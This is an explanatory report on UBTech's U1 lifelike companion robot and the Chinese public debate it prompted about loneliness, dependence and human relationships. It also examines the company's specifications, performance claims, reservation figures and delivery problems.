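# The Chinese debate over UBTech's U1 companion robot and human relationships

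## What is the U1 and what can it do?

The U1 is a life-size humanoid companion robot that UBTech Robotics, a company in Shenzhen, sells mainly for company, conversation and emotional support rather than work. UBTech launched it on 30 June 2026 in male and female forms, at prices of up to 990,000 yuan (about US$146,000). On 2 July, the state-owned newspaper Global Times reported in *Chinese tech firm unveils ‘robot companion,’ sparking debate* (2026) that the launch had started an argument on Chinese social media. Some people balked at the price. Others asked whether AI companions would cure loneliness or damage relationships between people. AI companions are software, with or without a body, designed for a continuing personal relationship with the user.

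The launch on 30 June ended a campaign of about six weeks. *UWORLD announces pre-sale of the world's first full-size bionic consumer humanoid robots* (Zhang, 2026) reports that UBTech's founder, Zhou Jian, introduced the consumer brand UWorld on 20 May, and that the company opened reservations on the shopping site JD.com on 2 June for a refundable deposit of 3,000 yuan. By the day of the launch, UBTech had counted more than 13,000 reservations. The company's English press release is dated 1 July, the day after the event.

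The debate depends on distinguishing loneliness, social isolation and emotional dependence, which are easy to confuse. Loneliness is the distress of having fewer or poorer relationships than one wants. Social isolation is having little contact with other people, whether or not it causes distress. A retired man on a hill farm who talks to a neighbour once a week, and likes it that way, is isolated but not lonely. A student who shares a dormitory room with five others but has nobody to confide in is lonely despite having plenty of contact. A robot might make her less lonely without adding anyone to her life, so evidence about its effect on loneliness doesn't establish its effect on isolation. Emotional dependence is reliance on a companion for comfort that the user cannot easily reduce and that harms other parts of life. A user who talks to a robot every evening is not necessarily dependent,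 but one who misses work because of it and has tried and failed to stop is.

### From the factory to the living room

Before UWorld, UBTech's humanoids went mainly to industry. The company was founded in 2012 and has traded on the Hong Kong stock exchange since December 2023. In 2025 it sold 1,079 full-size humanoids, which brought in 41 percent of its revenue, up from less than 3 percent the year before, according to *最高99万！优必选机器人卖爆，但实机有落差* (2026) in the business outlet 雷达财经. UBTech also sells logistics and education robots, and it has yet to make a profit.

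In interviews after the launch, carried by the financial daily 证券时报 in *最高近百万元的“赛博伴侣”，谁会买单？*, Zhou explained the turn to consumers. He expects industrial robots to end up as plain hardware, with every maker at about the same level, while home robots could support a market for software, content and services. Zhou sees two ways into the home, housework and emotional support. Housework needs software that models the physical world well, which nobody has finished building, whereas the large language models needed for conversation already exist. This explains much of the U1's design, which puts conversation and the face well ahead of the limbs. The trade journalist 文 (2026) reported in *优必选推出三款超仿生人形机器人* that UBTech itself concedes a mature all-round household robot is five to ten years off.

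Wang Wentao, of Chongqing University of Technology, told reporters that investors press robot makers for a story about the consumer market that will raise their valuations. Wang also said that a home robot needs to read emotions, perceive its surroundings and stop in an emergency, and that robots built for industry are weak at all three. The financial portal 东方财富网 published these remarks in *优必选仿生机器人开售，U1 Pro款深夜优惠1万元，有二次元玩家直言“一点吸引力都没有” 人形机器人家用场景为何难啃？* (2026).

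### Three machines under one name

The cheapest version, the U1 Lite, costs 119,800 yuan and consists of a head and torso. The U1 Pro, at 169,800 yuan, adds arms and legs. The U1 Ultra costs 880,000 yuan in the female form and 990,000 in the male. *人形机器人踩上“百万级”门槛* (李, 2026) attributes the difference to the male body's larger size, which requires more parts. All versions have silicone skin, and UBTech allows only adults to buy or operate them.

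Only the Ultra can walk, and 李 says it can also run and jump. The Lite and the Pro stay sitting or standing where their owner puts them, and their soft joints are bent by hand, according to *不做家务、只陪聊天，最高99万元的仿生机器人真要进家了* (2026) by the technology desk 凤凰网科技.

The male form is 183 cm tall and weighs 42 kg, and the female form is 168 cm tall and weighs 35.2 kg. Zhang gave these figures in early June for the model then open for reservation, the Pro, but 雷达财经 gives the same figures for the Ultra. One of these attributions is probably wrong, because only one of the two versions walks and they are unlikely to weigh exactly the same. 文 reports that the Lite weighs under 14 kg.

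UBTech's figure of 88 joints counts degrees of freedom, the separate ways in which parts of the body can move. Motors drive fewer than 88, at least in the cheapest version. 文 gives 24 motor-driven joints for the Lite and more than 60 for the Ultra. The 88 therefore presumably include joints that move only when somebody moves them. Jiao Jichao, a UBTech vice-president, told the Science and Technology Daily that the head alone has 19 powered joints (罗, 2026, *热点回应丨“赛博伴侣”走进现实了？*). If the Lite has the same head, that leaves five for the rest of its body. An employee of another robot maker told 谢 (2026, *优必选超仿生机器人亮相，预售订单破万台 你会买个“赛博伴侣”回家吗*) that most of the 88 probably serve small facial movements, at the expense of the limbs.

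UBTech's launch release (2026) says the whole U1 series can perform "up to 90%" of fundamental human movements. This is one of the company's most repeated claims, but it is hard to believe of the Pro, the version that people in the industry expected to sell best. Staff of UWorld's own shop on JD.com told reporters, according to 东方财富网, that the Pro can neither walk nor do housework. It can move its head and neck, make facial expressions and talk. The staff said any upgrade to its movement would be announced. In mid-November, *优必选首获消费级大单 渠道跑通但交付成关键胜负手* (2026), from the financial site 中财网, still described the Pro as a companion that stays in one place.

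In *UBTech's UWorld U1 tests demand for humanoid robots at home*, Cheng counts more than 300 facial micro-expressions, neck mobility and the ability to hold a posture among the movements. A generous list weighted toward these could reach 90 percent without including walking. UBTech's release contains no list, so nobody outside the company can check the figure.

The word "housework" is used just as loosely. UBTech's release lists "premium domestic service" among the U1's uses, and at least one user asked on the shop page whether the robot could do chores. 雷达财经 cites, at second hand, a person familiar with the matter who said that by "domestic service" UBTech means keeping people company at home. Zhou has argued that 100,000 to 200,000 yuan is not too much for a robot that does chores, gives emotional support and looks good. In 证券时报 the remark is clearly about future robots, and the two U1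 versions currently priced in that range do no chores.

### How it holds a conversation

The robot has cameras in its eyes, sensors in its chest and microphones, according to an AFP report published in Deccan Chronicle as *Chinese Company Rolls Out Hyper-Realistic Humanoid Robots for Companionship* (2026). Cheng also describes an electronic skin that registers where and how hard someone touches it, so that the robot can respond to a hug. The user does not need to say a wake word because the software determines when to speak based on what is happening in the room. This presumably means that the cameras and microphones stay on whenever the robot is on.

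The sensors send their data to what UBTech calls its emotional AI model, software that reads the user's mood and replies. UBTech says the model can distinguish more than 20 emotional states with over 90 percent accuracy. Its memory system, Agent Memory OS, records conversations and changes in the user's condition, and the company expects the replies to suit the user better as the record grows.

Two systems then produce the reply. The fast one reacts within 500 milliseconds, while the slow one reasons with models that have hundreds of billions of parameters, the numbers a language model learns in training. 谢 points out that the reply may sound kind even though the software has learned only the wording of sympathy. For example, when a user mentions a scolding from the boss, the software answers that the user must feel wronged.

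UBTech says a controller keeps the U1's lip movements within 20 milliseconds of its voice. Motors in the head pull the silicone skin into more than 30 small expressions, according to Luo, whose figure is a tenth of Cheng's. The face is the hard part to manufacture. The head contains 2,000 to 3,000 components, about 60 to 70 percent as many as an entire Walker S2, UBTech's industrial humanoid. The silicone also doesn't stretch in step with the steel underneath, so Jiao's engineers collected data on how each motor movement affects the skin. To match expressions to speech, they trained on simulated people because privacy concerns prevent them from collecting recordings from users on a large scale.

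*UBTech launches lifelike humanoid robots built for companionship in China* (Chang, 2026) reports that the emotional AI model runs on a Rockchip processor inside the robot and that data stays on the device. UBTech itself promises only "local-first processing" and "minimal cloud dependency", along with a right for users to view, export and delete their data. UBTech's weaker claim is more believable, because even in heavily compressed form, a hundred billion parameters take up about 50 gigabytes, more memory than the Rockchip chip can use. The slow system therefore probably runs on remote servers, at least in the cheaper versions, in which case some of what a user says would leave the house.

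All the performance figures come from UBTech: the 20 moods and their 90 percent accuracy, the half-second reaction, the 20 milliseconds for the lips, and the 90 percent of movements. The company's release cites no test for any of them, and neither do the newspapers that repeat them. This omission matters a good deal for mood recognition, because software that correctly sorts actors' posed expressions may do much worse with a tired person in a dim room. Despite the claimed 90 percent accuracy, Zhou acknowledged in 证券时报 a shortage of data for training the emotional AI model and thought it would take another year or two to get the model right.

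### What visitors saw at the launch

Reporters who talked to the robots in Shenzhen disagreed about how quickly they replied. 罗 noticed no delay, 东方财富网 noticed a slight one, and 证券时报 found that a U1 usually took several seconds to start answering. A pause of that length does not refute the 500-millisecond figure, which applies only to the fast system, but it is the delay a buyer would experience. The conflicting accounts of the lip movements are harder to reconcile. 凤凰网科技 found that the mouth hardly ever matched the speech, and likened the robot to a silicone doll with a moving head.

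The robots looked better from a distance. One danced a waltz with a human partner, and near the end a group walked the stage like fashion models, stumbling now and then, with at least one real person among them. After weeks of computer renderings and promotional films, some viewers complained online that the robots did not match the advertising. The machines on stage had stiffer faces and a visibly mechanical walk. Many viewers could not tell whether they were watching the Ultra, which costs nearly a million yuan, or the Pro, on which people had been placing deposits. 东方财富网 asked UBTech which model it was and got no useful answer. Only the Ultra can walk, so most people who placed deposits will get a robot that cannot do what the parade showed.

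Up close, the skin was more convincing than the movement. Visitors could see lip lines and veins on the hands. Reporters from 证券时报 felt as if they were being watched, but found the blinking unnatural and the silicone slightly sticky. Staff asked people not to touch the faces because the make-up would rub off. The robot is not waterproof, and owners can clean its skin only by wiping it with a damp cloth.

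UBTech responded most directly to complaints about battery life. A charge lasts two to four hours in all three versions, as 杨 (2026) noted in *售价百万的机器人伴侣续航只有四个小时*, and critics objected that this would not last a night. The company replied that two to four hours is normal for full-size humanoids, according to TechNode's *UBTECH says full-size humanoid robots typically run for only two to four* (2026), and added that it does not market the U1 as a boyfriend, girlfriend or romantic partner. The comparison is fair for the Ultra, but it does little to justify the battery life of the Lite and the Pro, which use no power for walking. It is also a comparison with robots that mostly work in factories, where they can charge between tasks without anyone minding their absence. The robot-industry source who spoke to 谢 also said that the casing tends to get hot during charging, and thought it was too early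 to talk of round-the-clock company.

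## Who took part in the debate, and what did they say?

The Global Times article of 2 July is based on three social media posts, a UBTech press release and remarks by Zhou Jian. It doesn't name the people who wrote the posts or give the number of likes or replies the posts received.

One post on the microblogging site Weibo welcomed the launch. Its writer thought the era of personal robots might have begun "quietly, and right now", with machines that understand their surroundings, navigate and carry out physical tasks. The writer was enthusiastic about household robots in general, and the description doesn't fit the stationary Lite and Pro models well.

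A woman on the lifestyle platform Xiaohongshu (known abroad as RedNote) described something closer to what UBTech is selling. She said she would gladly buy the robot if it gave her emotional support, reminded her to take her medicine and called the emergency services when she fell ill. She thought a companion that would "never betray you or abandon you" was worth the price, especially if she could choose its appearance. A phone or a watch can already handle much of the work of medicine reminders and emergency calls, so she would mainly be paying for a companion that wouldn't leave her.

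The reporters then describe the opposing worry, which they attribute only to "some", that robots designed as emotional companions could make users unhealthily dependent and further erode contact between people. These are two possible harms, and a person could suffer either without the other. The first is emotional dependence, and the second is displacement, meaning time or effort given to an AI companion that would otherwise have gone to people.

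In the last post, also from Weibo, a user wrote that people may pay close to a million yuan for a "perfect companion" that is "endlessly gentle and compliant", yet often want to leave real relationships at the first sign of friction. The user asked whether this was technological progress or a decline in our ability to build and sustain relationships. The article's headline is almost the same question, but it presents the robot itself as the possible threat, while the Weibo user saw the wish to buy one as a symptom of a decline that had already begun.

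The three anonymous posts, which a state-run newspaper chose for its English edition, show that some people hold these views, but not how common the views are. Chinese columnists had raised the same worry before the launch, and Chinese reporters found other would-be buyers, so the newspaper did not invent the disagreement.

### The company and its customers

Zhou defended the price to reporters, saying that it leaves a reasonable profit margin and will fall once UBTech produces in volume. He argued that people now want more than food and warmth, so emotional comfort has become a necessity. 严 (2026), in *最高卖99万，续航仅4小时？*, quotes him naming young people who live alone and the elderly as the main users at home. 谢 quotes him saying that the robot will never call you annoying and will keep you company in whatever you want to play. He and the Weibo critic more or less agree about what the robot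 offers, but disagree about whether unfailing patience is good for the person receiving it.

刁 (2026) reports in *“陪伴型”超仿生人形机器人首发订单量破万* that Tan Min, who runs the UWorld brand, called robot companionship an entirely new solution in the field of mental health. UBTECH also promised to donate 100 robots to mental well-being programmes, but neither the claim nor the donation is evidence that the robot helps anyone's mental health.

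The would-be buyers whom reporters found were less committed than one would expect from the reservation total. 谢 spoke to a 40-year-old woman in Hangzhou who lives alone and has long played otome games (romance games made for women). The promotional video looked so lifelike that she paid the deposit to find out what a robot's company would feel like. When she saw the full price, she decided to think about it a little longer. Another player, whom the National Business Daily's *“机器人伴侣”订单火爆，却被吐槽“货不对板”！* (2026) calls Xiao Shi, had expected to pay about 150,000 yuan, close to the actual price of the Pro. She wanted a robot that looked like a character from her favourite game. UBTech had hinted at licensing deals before the launch but announced none there, and she lost interest. Neither woman hesitated because of how a robot might affect her relationships.

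Including the Xiaohongshu user, the coverage features three individual would-be buyers, all of them women. The group is too small to represent the market, and two of the three were game fans, but it doesn't fit the common picture of a robot girlfriend for lonely men. The elderly, who are prominent in Zhou's account, are absent from these interviews.

### Rival makers, lawyers and academics

Li Qingdu, founder of the Shanghai robot company 卓益得, told 胡 (2026), in *仿生机器人订单超预期，机器陪伴经济价值几何？*, that robots for emotional company are relatively easy to bring to market now that large language models exist. Factory buyers, by contrast, calculate the return on their investment. Yet Li sells his own lifelike robot, Moya, to businesses, mainly for reception work, care and entertainment. He said that emotional company for adults becomes troublesome once it touches on ethics, and that it carries considerable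 risk and dispute in China.

Wu Heng's Shenzhen start-up makes a robot called Su Yan, which it sells only abroad, for US$7,999. He raised the money on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter from 129 backers, most of them between 35 and 55. He describes them as young people living alone, older people whose children have left home, and people under heavy pressure. His team gave Su Yan the manner of a psychological counsellor because he thinks people who have been hurt prefer a mature, understanding companion. Both men have a commercial interest in saying that demand is large. Their caution about Chinese consumers is more persuasive because it means giving up sales close to home.

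谢 reports that some practitioners questioned whether AI companionship meets a real need, since even the smoothest conversation is a product of training data. Others told her that it offers a "fourth relationship", distinct from those with people, pets and tools, and that it appeals because it carries no judgement or burden.

The lawyers talked more about regulation than about love. Zhu Junchao, a founding partner of the law firm 垦丁, told 胡 that a very lifelike body makes it easier to confuse a machine with a person, so such robots may face closer scrutiny than companion apps. Yan Jianguo, a legal scholar and a deputy to the National People's Congress, chairs the legal advisory committee that UBTech set up on launch day. He told 罗 that fitting humanoid robots into the law was new to the committee too. UBTech presents its outside experts as independent reviewers, although it appointed Yan itself.

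Xu Ke, who directs a centre for digital economy and legal innovation at the University of International Business and Economics in Beijing, wants continuous legal oversight, with risks assessed as they appear and intervention when the time is right. He was speaking about AI in general, but Hu included his remarks in her article on the robots. The academics in the launch coverage spoke mainly about law and technology. Few, if any, were psychologists or sociologists who study loneliness and relationships.

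### From the June reservations to the first deliveries

The worry about relationships came first, before the final prices were public. On 13 June, eleven days after reservations opened, the National Business Daily's *“机器人男友”“赛博伴侣”即将上线！* (2026) warned in its headline that technology may race ahead but society needs time to prepare psychologically. A second headline in the paper that day reported 3,800 reservations in ten days and an industry warning about ethical hazards.

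Ten days later Xu Jianhui, who works in a municipal policy research office in Anhui province, published a column on the same theme, *别让“完美算法”隔绝了真实人间* (2026). Xu accepted that people were reserving the robot out of a real hunger for company and understanding. But he argued that people grow close through quarrels, compromise and tolerance, and that a companion built to keep its user coming back offers none of these. Someone used to it, he wrote, may turn away from human relationships. He also pointed out that users would reveal their emotional needs and mental health to the machine. He cited no research to support his claim about relationships, and no customer had yet received a U1.

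At the launch, the prices drew gasps, and the machines on stage disappointed people who had seen the films. Zhou was already responding to comparisons with a "silicone doll" that day, according to the headline of 吴 (2026), *优必选超仿生人形机器人11.98万起，周剑回应“硅胶娃娃”质疑*. He also started a separate argument about jobs by telling the audience to cherish the last years of toiling as "oxen and horses", slang for overworked employees, because robots would be doing the work within five, ten or twenty years. Evin (2026), in *珍惜作为“牛马”的最后光阴？*, thought the remark would probably feed public anxiety and blamed UBTech's publicity department for letting it through. Some of the anger at UBTech in early July was therefore about jobs rather than companionship.

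The columnists returned to the subject of relationships within days. Chen Bai's essay in the Economic Observer, *机器人伴侣* (2026), is mostly about the gap between the real robots and those in films, and dismisses the machines as toys that no normal person would mistake for human. It ends with Stanislaw Lem's novel *Solaris*, in which an alien ocean recreates a man's lover and he comes to see his own pain reflected in her. Chen would rather people rebuild their ties with one another in an imperfect world than look for a perfect reflection. Guo Baozhe, of Nantong Institute of Technology, argued in the Beijing News that perfect company could give people a false idea of real relationships (*机器人伴侣，也要“防沉迷”*, 2026). Gu Mengmeng (2026), in *机器人越来越像人，我们准备好了吗？*, considered the spread of such robots inevitable and wanted the rules in place beforehand.

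On 4 July, the day Chen's essay appeared, two industry bodies issued a joint statement on companion robots that opposed, among other things, advertising them as replacements for human companionship. UBTech endorsed it the same day. On 6 July, the company denied that the U1 was a romantic partner and described emotional companionship as a direction that the state encourages. Less than a week earlier, Tan had told the launch audience that love is the world's eternal antidote. The trade site RFID世界网, in *优必选回应仿生机器人伦理与续航问题* (2026), linked the change of tone to the industry statement and to the Interim Measures, China's rules on human-like AI services, due to take effect on 15 July. That seems right, though UBTech has not given this as its reason.

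By then, a popular joke about the battery was that a robot costing 990,000 yuan "won't last one night", which invites the sexual reading that UBTech was trying to rule out. One user quoted in the Beijing News's *99万机器人续航撑不过一晚？* (2026) complained that the robot would have to look for a charger before the conversation had warmed up.

Longer and darker pieces appeared in late July. In *第一批性爱机器人，满足了谁？* (2026), the essayist 三伏 began with a sketch from the 1996 Spring Festival television gala. A man tries out his robot girlfriend's gentle, tidy and understanding modes, and ends by shouting at the malfunctioning machine that people, for all their faults, at least know pain. 三伏 likened the male U1 to the paper figures made for funerals and remarked that God loves the world while robots love only the rich. The essay discusses the U1 alongside products from 梦伴机器人, a company that openly makes sex robots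 and had just announced three rounds of funding. 三伏 warned that where the line between the virtual and the real blurs, a cliff edge may not be far away.

The debate reached light entertainment in August, when the video account 赛博对话 posted *当机器人伴侣成为现实…* (2026), a clip of a host asking guests whether a person who has a partner and also owns a robot is cheating. This question was more practical than those in most of the columns because it considered the robot owner's human partner.

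Deliveries might have brought evidence into the debate. 证券时报's *优必选U1系列线上线下订单已超1.3万台* (2026) said they would start on 16 September. On 28 September, after reports that the Pro had been delayed until 30 November, the National Business Daily asked both the shop on JD.com and UBTech about the delay (*仿生机器人交付延期？*, 2026). The shop replied that the robot was still on pre-sale and had not been delivered. UBTech said that the reports were wrong and that it had begun shipping in batches, in the order of reservation. Both answers could be true if the first batches went to customers who had not ordered through that shop. Either way, almost nobody had lived with the robot after more than three months of debate.

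### Relationships compared with price, quality and privacy

Seven accounts from early July describe what people were reacting to. Journalists based them on their impressions of social media, and none includes a count of posts.

| Account | Price | Quality or battery | Privacy or safety | Relationships |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global Times, 2 July | yes | – | – | yes |
| National Business Daily, 2 July | yes | yes | – | – |
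| Chen, 4 July | yes | yes | yes | – |
| 罗, 6 July | – | – | yes | – |
| 澎湃新闻, 6 July | yes | yes | – | "ethics" |
| Beijing News, 6 July | – | yes | – | the word "partner" |
| RFID世界网, 8 July | – | yes | – | yes |

*跌超10%，优必选回应仿生机器人伦理争议* (澎湃新闻, 2026) covers UBTech's reply to its critics and mentions ethics, but doesn't explain what people meant by it. 罗 lists the public's other concerns as technology and mass production.

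Six of the seven accounts mention price or quality, and two clearly mention relationships. Only RFID世界网 gives a ranking, with battery life first and the replacement of human partners second, but it provides no figures. Relationships were probably a substantial but minority theme among ordinary users, and the Global Times headline gives them more prominence than most Chinese coverage did. The columnists gave more attention to relationships than to price or quality. Chen, for instance, says people online were complaining about price, poor demonstrations, and safety and privacy, and then raises human ties himself.

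### What surveys can add

None of this coverage cites an opinion poll on robot partners. The nearest large survey is by Ding Yu, a sociologist at Sun Yat-sen University in Guangzhou, whom *4个虚拟伴侣，让这位社会学家重新思考亲密关系* (彭, 2026) profiled at the end of October. Ding and her students collected 21,749 questionnaires from unmarried people born between 1990 and 2005, in all 34 of China's provincial-level regions and among Chinese people overseas. The survey covered attitudes to love, marriage and having children, so it doesn't measure how many respondents would want a robot partner or would object to somebody else having one. The sample's size also doesn't make it representative, which depends on how the researchers found the respondents.

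Ding's interviews are more directly relevant to the dispute. Over four years, she had relationships with four virtual partners herself, including game characters and chatbots, and talked at length to otome players and users of AI companions. In the first year or two, her interviewees were eager to say that they could tell the virtual from the real. Later, more of them simply said that it was good in the virtual world, a change that 彭 links partly to better technology. The interviewees had already chosen virtual partners, so their growing ease is weak evidence of how the wider public feels.

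They do complicate the Weibo critic's picture of what such people want. In one scene that players especially liked, a surgeon hurrying to an operation only glances at the heroine, who has waited a long time to see him. Players were glad that he had not stopped work for her. Ding takes this as a sign that women want closeness along with independence and equality. So at least some of the people drawn to artificial partners admire a character who is not always available, unlike the robot Zhou was promising them.

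## What do the reservations show about demand?

On launch day, UBTech reported 13,361 reservations for the U1. Several Chinese reports compared that figure with the 1,079 full-size humanoids the company sold in 2025. 胡 wrote that the orders seemed to prove that emotional comfort has a more promising market than robots that take over people's work.

The 1,079 were completed sales, at an average of about 760,000 yuan each, while a reservation was only a place in a queue, held by the refundable deposit. According to 钛媒体's *陪伴类机器人卖了5000台，优必选能松口气了？*, UBTech's orders came mainly from factories and from data-collection centres led by local governments or state firms. The robots sold were also more than 160 cm tall, which is part of the definition of "full-size" in the Shenzhen Development and Reform Commission's *UBTECH leads world in full-size* (2026). A U1 Lite is only a head and torso, so it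 would presumably not qualify.

### How the count rose

Reservations opened on 2 June. The National Business Daily reported more than 2,110 by 7 June and 3,800 after ten days, and 钛媒体 reported more than 5,000 by 21 June. Most of these figures are minimums, so the daily averages below are rough.

| Day of the sale | Reservations | Average added per day since the previous count |
|---|---|---|
| Day 6 (7 June) | over 2,110 | about 350 |
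| Day 10 (11 June) | about 3,800 | about 420 |
| Day 20 (21 June) | over 5,000 | about 120 |
| Day 29 (30 June) | 13,361 | about 930 |

Interest seems to have faded in the middle of the month and then risen nearly eightfold. Part of the jump may be real, since UBTech was promoting the launch heavily and its shares were in the news. But the company also seems to have changed what it counted. The June totals came from the shopping sites JD.com and Tmall, while 证券时报 described the launch-day figure as online and offline orders combined. Some offline orders could have come from businesses that negotiated their own terms, so they may not all have come with a 3,000 yuan deposit.

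Most of the total of 13,361 probably came from online customers. 谢 wrote on 6 July that the shopping platform was showing more than 10,000 reservations with the deposit paid. If nearly all of those dated from before the launch, offline orders made up no more than about a quarter of the total.

The published number of reservations more than doubled in a single afternoon. The last figure before the event was "over 5,000", according to *优必选打起“感情牌”，赛博情感陪伴是一门好生意吗？* (2026), from the business publication 阿尔法工场. Zhou Jian then announced more than 10,000 in his speech, and Tan Min gave 13,361 when she presented the product. TechNode's *UBTECH unveils consumer humanoid robot U1* (2026) reports Zhou's figure as 11,000. The figures are consistent, because all but Tan's were minimums, but UBTech had good reason to hold back the largest until the event. Its shares rose 7.5 percent that day, fell almost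 10 percent on 2 July and rose 17.6 percent on 3 July, according to 雷达财经.

### What the deposit committed a customer to

A deposit committed the customer to very little. 3DM's *全尺寸“机器人伴侣”热卖 10天预售3800台* (2026) reported that customers could ask for a full refund at any time and that UBTech would start collecting the balance on 16 July. UBTech didn't announce prices until 30 June, so almost everyone in the launch-day count had reserved a robot without knowing what it would cost.

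Reserving a U1 cost the customer almost nothing. Someone who reserved on the first day gave up the use of 3,000 yuan for about six weeks, which would have cost her about 5 yuan in interest at 1.5 percent a year. In return, she got a place in the queue and could decide whether to buy after seeing the price.

The early reservations show more interest than clicks would, because each required a 3,000 yuan deposit. 3DM put the total collected after ten days at over 10 million yuan, which fits 3,800 customers paying that amount (11.4 million). The deposit is a noticeable sum for most people. 谢 quotes an average monthly spend of 5,380 yuan for single people aged 25 to 40, so for them it equals more than half a month's spending.

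If all 13,361 reservations carried a deposit, UBTech held about 40 million yuan. Selling that many U1 Lites, the cheapest version at 119,800 yuan, would bring in about 1.6 billion yuan. Selling that many Pros would bring in almost 2.3 billion, which is more than UBTech's entire revenue in 2025. The deposit was 2.5 percent of the price of a Lite, 1.8 percent of the price of a Pro and 0.3 percent of the price of a male Ultra.

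UBTech would earn the 1.6 billion if every customer paid for a Lite, and about 160 million if one in ten did. The headline figure on 30 June would have been the same in both cases.

There are reasons to expect many people to drop out. For a single person with the average spending that 谢 quotes, a Lite costs as much as 22 months of spending, and a Pro nearly 32. The total also includes the woman in Hangzhou who paid the deposit out of curiosity and then hesitated when she saw the price, counted the same as anyone who had already decided to buy. We can't tell from one customer how common her reaction was, but the terms of the sale invited people to do what she did.

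### Payments and refunds

胡 noted on 2 July that actual sales would not be known until customers paid their balances in the middle of the month. UBTech published its next results on 28 August, six weeks after payment opened. The business review in UBTech's *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026) describes the U1 several times but gives no number of orders, paid balances or refunds.

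The half-year sales figures couldn't show demand for the U1 because the period ended on the day it launched. UBTech sold 921 full-size humanoids in those six months, none of them listed under consumer products. Most of the revenue came from the industrial Walker S2, and the U1 had not yet gone into mass production, according to the 21st Century Business Herald's *优必选发力仿生机器人，三天两签渠道大单* (2026).

The same announcement contains weak evidence that few people paid. UBTECH listed two matters that had arisen since June, a share conversion and a change in how it would use money from a share sale, and stated that nothing else had significantly affected the group. Thousands of customers paying for robots would have brought in a good deal of new money. The evidence is weak because companies don't usually list ordinary sales among such matters.

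### Deliveries, promised and possible

When reservations opened, Zhang reported that deliveries would finish by 15 September. At the launch, UBTech said they would start on 16 September. A customer who had reserved in early June therefore learned at the launch both the price and that the robot would arrive later than she had expected.

In late September, UBTech denied that the Pro would be delayed to 30 November. It told the National Business Daily that it was already shipping, but did not say how many robots it had shipped.

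UBTech's plans had been much larger. In late June, 钛媒体 reported that the company expected to make about 10,000 U1s in 2026 and was aiming separately for the capacity to make 10,000 industrial humanoids. At the launch, executives promised to deliver 10,000 U1s by the end of the year and said the company had set up a new factory in Shenzhen to do so, according to 阿尔法工场. Zhou said, slightly more cautiously, that UBTech would strive to deliver the orders within the year, the National Business Daily reported.

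In August, UBTech mentioned only one annual production target, 10,000 full-size humanoids. KrASIA's *UBTech's full-size humanoid robot revenue jumps 1,445% in H1 2026* applies this figure to the whole category. If that's right, UBTech had halved its combined production plan in two months. The figure may instead be the old industrial target under a broader name.

By mid-November even that looked out of reach. 中财网 summarised research reports from unnamed firms, in which analysts estimated that an order for 400 U1 Pros was 20 to 27 percent of the most UBTech could deliver in the year. This implies a maximum of roughly 1,500 to 2,000 robots, at best a fifth of the 10,000 promised. The analysts blamed a low yield of usable silicone skin, an unsettled supply of custom motors and a factory in Guangxi that was late in starting production.

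The ceiling probably covers only the U1, though this isn't certain. UBTech had already sold 921 other humanoids by June, so a combined limit of 1,500 to 2,000 would leave very little for its main industrial business. If the ceiling does cover only the U1, setting aside the 400 leaves 1,100 to 1,600 robots for everybody else in 2026, enough for 8 to 12 percent of the launch-day reservations.

Most people on the list therefore had no chance of receiving a U1 by the end of the year. A low delivery figure would be evidence of production problems. Only the figures for balances paid and deposits returned could show that customers had lost interest.

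### The car dealer's 400

The order behind the analysts' calculation came from Yongda, a Hong Kong-listed chain of luxury car dealerships, which signed an agreement with UBTech on 11 November. At the list price of 169,800 yuan, 400 Pros cost about 67.9 million yuan. Reporters calculated that total from the price on JD.com, according to the National Business Daily's *机器人车模来了！* (2026). The actual total may be lower, because bulk buyers can usually get a discount.

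Yongda intends to use the robots for product demonstrations, sales promotion and customer service. The two companies also plan a showroom in Shanghai for UBTech's full range. The newspaper's headline calls the U1s robot "car models", a term for the women who pose beside vehicles at motor shows.

UBTech also wants access to Yongda's dealerships in many cities and its long list of wealthy customers. Analysts summarised by 中财网 thought Yongda's showrooms could let people try the robots, rent them out, repair them locally and gather training data. They considered this sales route more important than the immediate income. Yongda is therefore partly a buyer and partly a retailer, and some of its 400 robots are meant for testing whether anyone else wants one. This makes the order very weak evidence that people want a robot for company.

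UBTech said in September that it was shipping in order of reservation, yet in November it promised Yongda, a new customer, 400 robots before the end of the year. Robots were scarce, so most of the people ahead of Yongda may not have paid. It is equally plausible that UBTech kept a separate allocation for businesses or moved a valuable partner to the front of the queue.

The 21st Century Business Herald called Yongda's purchase the first publicly disclosed bulk order for UBTech's consumer humanoids. Two days earlier, UBTech had signed an agreement with a subsidiary of state-owned China Telecom. The two companies set a joint target of 100,000 devices over three years, including wheeled humanoids and other products as well as lifelike ones. The subsidiary did not order any devices, although some reports described the agreement as a sales deal for 100,000 robots. UBTech's shares still rose by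 about 19 percent over the next three trading days.

The Herald remained doubtful about household demand and cited Jiao Jichao's earlier estimate that humanoid robots were at least eight to ten years from entering homes.

### Who wants one, and what for?

UBTech released its order total without the details needed to judge demand. Humanoid.guide's *UBTECH unveils UWORLD U1 humanoids with claimed 13,361 orders* pointed out that the launch release didn't separate paid orders from unpaid ones. It is also unclear how many customers were businesses, or how the private customers divided by sex and age. The three women in the press coverage are little evidence of who the customers are, since reporters looking for fans of romance games will mostly find women.

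Businesses could account for a good part of the offline orders. UBTECH has always advertised the U1 for commercial as well as home use, in settings that include reception desks, care homes, tourist attractions and research laboratories. A rival's orders suggest that businesses will buy such robots. Li Qingdu told 胡 that he had more than 1,000 orders for his lifelike robot Moya, which he sells mainly to businesses. The figure is his own, but it shows how a maker could collect many orders for lifelike robots without selling any to lonely people.

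Private customers have several possible motives too. Curiosity is the best documented, through the Hangzhou buyer. Some people may have hoped to resell. An early place would be valuable if UBTech delivers in order of reservation and can make only a couple of thousand robots, and because the deposit is refundable, reserving one puts little money at risk. Nobody in the coverage admitted to this motive, so it is a guess.

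Others presumably do want company. Full payment would be much better evidence of that than a deposit, though not conclusive, since a rich person might pay in full out of curiosity. How much owners use the robot several months after delivery would be more revealing, because those who bought it for company should still be talking to it, while those who bought it as a novelty may have stopped.

Market forecasts don't resolve the uncertainty about demand. 谢 cites an estimate from the research firm 中研普华 that Chinese spending on AI companionship will grow from 3.87 billion yuan in 2025 to nearly 60 billion in 2028. 阿尔法工场 quotes the brokerage Guotai Junan, which put potential demand for companion robots at about 420 billion yuan among the elderly and 500 billion among the young. The brokerage based its estimates on the growth of the markets for pets, collectible toys and health-monitoring watches.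 Pets also provide companionship, but a cat costs far less than a U1, and cats have a much longer record of satisfying their owners.

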